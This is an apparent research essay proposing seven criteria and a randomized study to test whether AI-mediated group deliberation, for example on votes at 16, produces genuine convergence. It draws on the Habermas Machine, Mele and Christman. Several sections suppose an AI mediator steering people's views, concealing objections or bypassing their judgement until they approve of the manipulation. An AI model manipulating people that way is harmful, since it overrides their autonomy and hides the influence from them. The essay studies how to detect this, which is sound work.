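The existing evidence is suggestive. *Beyond Polarization* found a link between examples and persuasion in college discussions, and it was about twice as strong among people who hadn't spoken on the topic as among participants as a whole. But the arguments weren't assigned at random, and their quality is hard to measure. When four graduate students judged whether 40 statements supported, opposed or were neutral towards a proposal, all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. Judging the quality of an argument is presumably harder.

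Another check is the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's policy preferences fit its reasons. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses an average rise of about 0.099 in human groups as its reference. When groups of AI agents received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their scores rose by about 0.029, and they fell on contested topics such as Swiss healthcare reform. Organizers therefore can't replace people with simulated participants in this test.

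People can also give sincere reasons for a view they never reasoned their way to. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to moral questions. Participants missed most of the reversals and often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that people reasoned their way to a view, unless they also respond to the quality of arguments in the experiment.

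### 6. People stand by the change once they know how it happened

A participant may be happy with her new view only because she doesn't know what the AI left out. After the last survey, organizers could tell her which model wrote the drafts, what it was instructed and trained to favor, and which ideas it introduced. She would then read the best case for her old view, written by somebody who holds it, and answer the survey again in private. This applies Yudkowsky's condition that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

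Reading a strong argument will change some people's minds whether or not they changed them earlier, so the result needs a baseline. Participants who never changed their views should also read the best case against their views. If 15% of them switch, and 15% of the people who had changed their minds switch back, the new views are about as stable as the views that never changed. If 40% switch back instead, many of the changes probably depended on something people hadn't known or considered.

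The disclosure could also make people reject a change they had good reasons for. Tessler and colleagues note that some people distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform better than the alternative. To measure how much of the reversal comes from distrust of AI in particular, researchers could give participants in human-mediated groups an equally detailed account of their mediator's role.

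The more serious problem is that successful manipulation may leave people approving of the manipulation itself.

### 7. The procedure can end in disagreement

Agreement on one question is weak evidence of genuine convergence if the procedure produces agreement on every question. Organizers should record how often groups end further apart than they began and how often the mediator reports finding no common ground. They should also include a question on which people's values plainly conflict. If mediated groups agree on it as readily as on the other questions, the procedure is probably creating the agreement.

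Yudkowsky wanted an AI that acts for humanity to recognize when people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory to act on. In those cases, he thought it should leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

An AI can improve a discussion without bringing people's views together. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views, but their policy positions didn't change.

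This test can miss disagreement when the wording is vague. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* reports that groups containing AI agents can converge strongly on expressions that are more abstract and less grounded in human experience. People may all accept that "young people deserve a voice" but disagree about what it implies. Organizers can check by asking each person privately how the text applies to a particular case, such as whether 17-year-olds should vote in a national referendum.

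### One study that tests all seven

A single randomized study could apply all seven criteria to the voting age. It would involve 368 groups of five:

- 184 groups use an AI mediator.
- 92 groups read the same briefing and talk with a human moderator.
- 92 sets of five people only answer the surveys.

The AI groups would differ in which of two models they use, whether the mediator's instructions emphasize the case for or against votes at 16, and whether the starting draft is made only of participants' own sentences or includes a new proposal. Each of the eight combinations would have 23 groups, so each of the three comparisons would have 92 groups on either side. If the AI makes no difference, the study has about a 93% chance of passing each comparison at the half-point margin and about an 80% chance of passing all three.

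Participants would first answer privately and report any AI system they had already consulted about the subject. Besides the question about the voting age, they would answer one where a common factual mistake causes most of the disagreement and another where values conflict. During the session, they would read arguments that vary in strength and popularity. They would answer privately again at the end and six weeks later. They would learn about the AI's role and read the best case for their old view only after the six-week answers. If they learned about the AI's role earlier, it would be impossible to tell how long a change in their answers would have lasted without the disclosure.

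The calculation assumes that group averages vary by 0.8. If people mostly copied the first speaker, the averages would vary much more, making the comparisons between AI systems too imprecise. But the study would already have shown that people's final positions depended on their group.

The study needs 1,840 people to complete the first session. Recruiting 2,300 would allow for a loss of one in five. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* lost 21% of its participants in one experiment and 15% in the other, although sessions took less than an hour, and it excluded a whole group when one member dropped out. The Habermas Machine experiments had more than twice as many participants as this study would need to recruit. Keeping people for six weeks would be harder, and organizers would need to check whether those who changed their minds were more likely to leave.

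### How existing procedures measure up

The table applies the criteria to deliberative polls, the Habermas Machine and the trial of AI-guided reflection by Li and colleagues.

| Criterion | Deliberative polls | Habermas Machine | AI-guided reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More convergence than a retest control | Mixed: met in 2023, failed in 2022 | Met for which side people take; untested for spread | Untested: every group held a discussion |
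| 2. Private and lasting | Private; lasting untested | Private; lasting untested | Private; lasting untested |
| 3. Groups finish together | Untested; seating affected views at similar town meetings | Partly: some evidence of shared shifts on five of nine questions | Untested |
| 4. Survives a different AI | No AI mediator; a different briefing untested | Untested; the bias test was inconclusive | Partly: people without the AI moved the same way, but there was only one model |
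| 5. Reasons over numbers | Partly: examples strengthened the link between arguments and opinion change | Untested | Untested: arguments improved, but nobody linked them to opinion change |
| 6. Survives disclosure | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 7. Can end in disagreement | Met | Partly: always writes a joint statement, but members may still disagree | Met |

Most of the gaps are missing tests, and some would be easy to fill. A follow-up survey costs little compared with recruiting the groups. Tessler and colleagues already told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so they could also have explained that its training rewarded statements people would endorse.

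The Habermas Machine could handle disagreement better while still producing joint statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement.

### When every group shares the same bias

A whole society can make the same mistake. In April 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a Swiss canton, voted against letting women vote in cantonal affairs, and Switzerland's highest court overruled them later that year. If organizers had divided those men into groups to deliberate, many of the groups might have reached the same conclusion. The men might have explained their view fluently, held it for years and kept it after learning everything about how the deliberation was run. Changing the AI wouldn't have exposed the mistake if every model had learned from texts by people like them.

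The best protection is to vary the people as well as the AI. Organizers should include those whom the decision affects, and repeat the study in places and among generations with different customs. The men in Appenzell would have faced a harder test if half of each group had been women. In deliberations about the voting age, some groups should include 16-year-olds.

This reduces the problem without removing it, since no choice of participants can eliminate a bias that all living people share. But not everything a culture teaches is a bias. Extrapolation starts from people's own standards, most of which they learned from others. If members of a community value hospitality because they grew up with it, and still value it after learning how other societies live, their upbringing is no reason to disregard the value. The safest way to report a result is to name the population, for example by saying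 that adults in one country converge on letting people vote at 16, without claiming that humanity would.

### When manipulated people approve

Philosophers of autonomy disagree about whether a person's approval can make a value her own. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues that this depends on her attitude to how she acquired the value. Roughly, a value is hers if she didn't resist its development when she attended to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, unimpaired and free of self-deception. Asking participants to reconsider after disclosure is a practical version of this test.

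In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes a case that suggests approval is not enough. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her values herself. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things, and her dean wants her to be more productive. Without her knowledge, he has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth now approves of her devotion to philosophy as fully as Ann approves of hers. Mele holds that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life.

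Christman could reply that brainwashing impairs reflection, so Beth's approval doesn't count. That may be right, but an organizer who interviewed Beth and Ann might hear the same answers from both. Mele's approach is more useful here because it focuses on the process, which organizers can vary. If participants adopt whatever position the mediator is told to favour, however good the arguments are, the mediator is probably bypassing their judgement, and their later approval shouldn't make the convergence count as extrapolation.

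Organizers can also ask participants, before the mediator can affect their standards, which influences they would accept, such as new facts or other people's experiences, and which they would want to undo, such as a draft that concealed objections. If a participant later approves of a change that came about in a way she had rejected, organizers should treat the change as doubtful, because the mediator may have affected her standards too. Her earlier standards shouldn't automatically rule out the change, since she may also have learned something about influence.

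Rejecting every influence that works without argument would go too far. Parents give children values long before the children can assess reasons, and a person may come to value carers because she has spent time with one. Mele's case is troubling because the dean replaced values that Beth had formed as an adult and gave her no chance to consider the change. An AI mediator should at least let people see its influence and refuse it, as Beth's dean did not.

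### When the tests reject real learning

Strict criteria will sometimes reject a change that people would endorse on full reflection. Suppose one member of a five-person group knows a 16-year-old carer, and hearing about the carer leads all five to support votes at 16. The other groups never hear about the carer and stay divided. The first group fails the test of whether separate groups reach the same conclusion, although its members may have learned something important.

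After this failure, organizers could give half of the other groups the carer's story, along with the best reply to it, and give the rest an equally vivid story that has nothing to do with voting. If the groups that hear the carer's story also change their views, the first group's change probably didn't depend on its particular members. If they don't, the storyteller's status or charm becomes a more likely explanation.

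Learning can also fail other criteria. Someone may see that a rule is unfair before she can say why. She may understand a good argument and forget it within six weeks. A group may need to become more divided before it finds a better view.

Requiring convergence to pass all seven criteria would therefore exclude much real learning. Suppose real learning has a 90% chance of passing each criterion, homogenization has a 50% chance, and the results are independent. Only 48% of real learning would pass all seven, compared with 0.8% of homogenization. If passing five were enough, 97% of real learning would pass, but so would 23% of homogenization.

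Simply counting passes can also mislead because the results aren't independent. A mediator that steers every group the same way could meet six of the seven criteria, failing only when organizers change the AI, and steering would still fully explain the agreement.

### Graded verdicts and irreversible uses

A graded verdict would list the explanations that remain plausible and how strong the evidence is against the others. If a group converges more than the control and its members keep their new views in private, organizers can say that people's stated views really changed. If separate groups with differently slanted mediators also reach similar views, organizers can add that neither the group nor the AI explains where people ended up. Evidence that people respond to reasons and stand by the change after disclosure would support the stronger claim that they moved towards what they would want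 on reflection. A test that wasn't run should lower confidence but not count as a failure.

How much confidence a decision needs depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Suppose acting on a correct verdict brings a benefit B, and acting on a mistaken one causes a harm H. Acting is worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, if the probability that the verdict is correct is greater than:

H / (H + B)

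When the harm and the benefit are equal, a probability above 50% is enough. When the harm is 20 times the benefit, the probability must exceed about 95%. The harm tends to be large for irreversible decisions because people can't correct the mistake once they notice it.

An AI company might use a group's agreement to choose how a chatbot answers questions about voting, if it can change the answers next month. It would need much stronger evidence to build the same agreement into a system that people couldn't later correct. In that case, it seems reasonable to require strong results on all seven criteria, from independent researchers in several countries, and even then to look for a design that leaves the decision open. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that an AI needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it.

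Waiting can also do harm, and the comparison should include that harm. If 16-year-olds ought to have the vote, each election held before the rules change denies them a say that they can't be given later. This is a reason to look for reversible steps, such as the mediator's proposal to start with local elections and hold a review. A council could reasonably try that on evidence too weak to justify changing a constitution.
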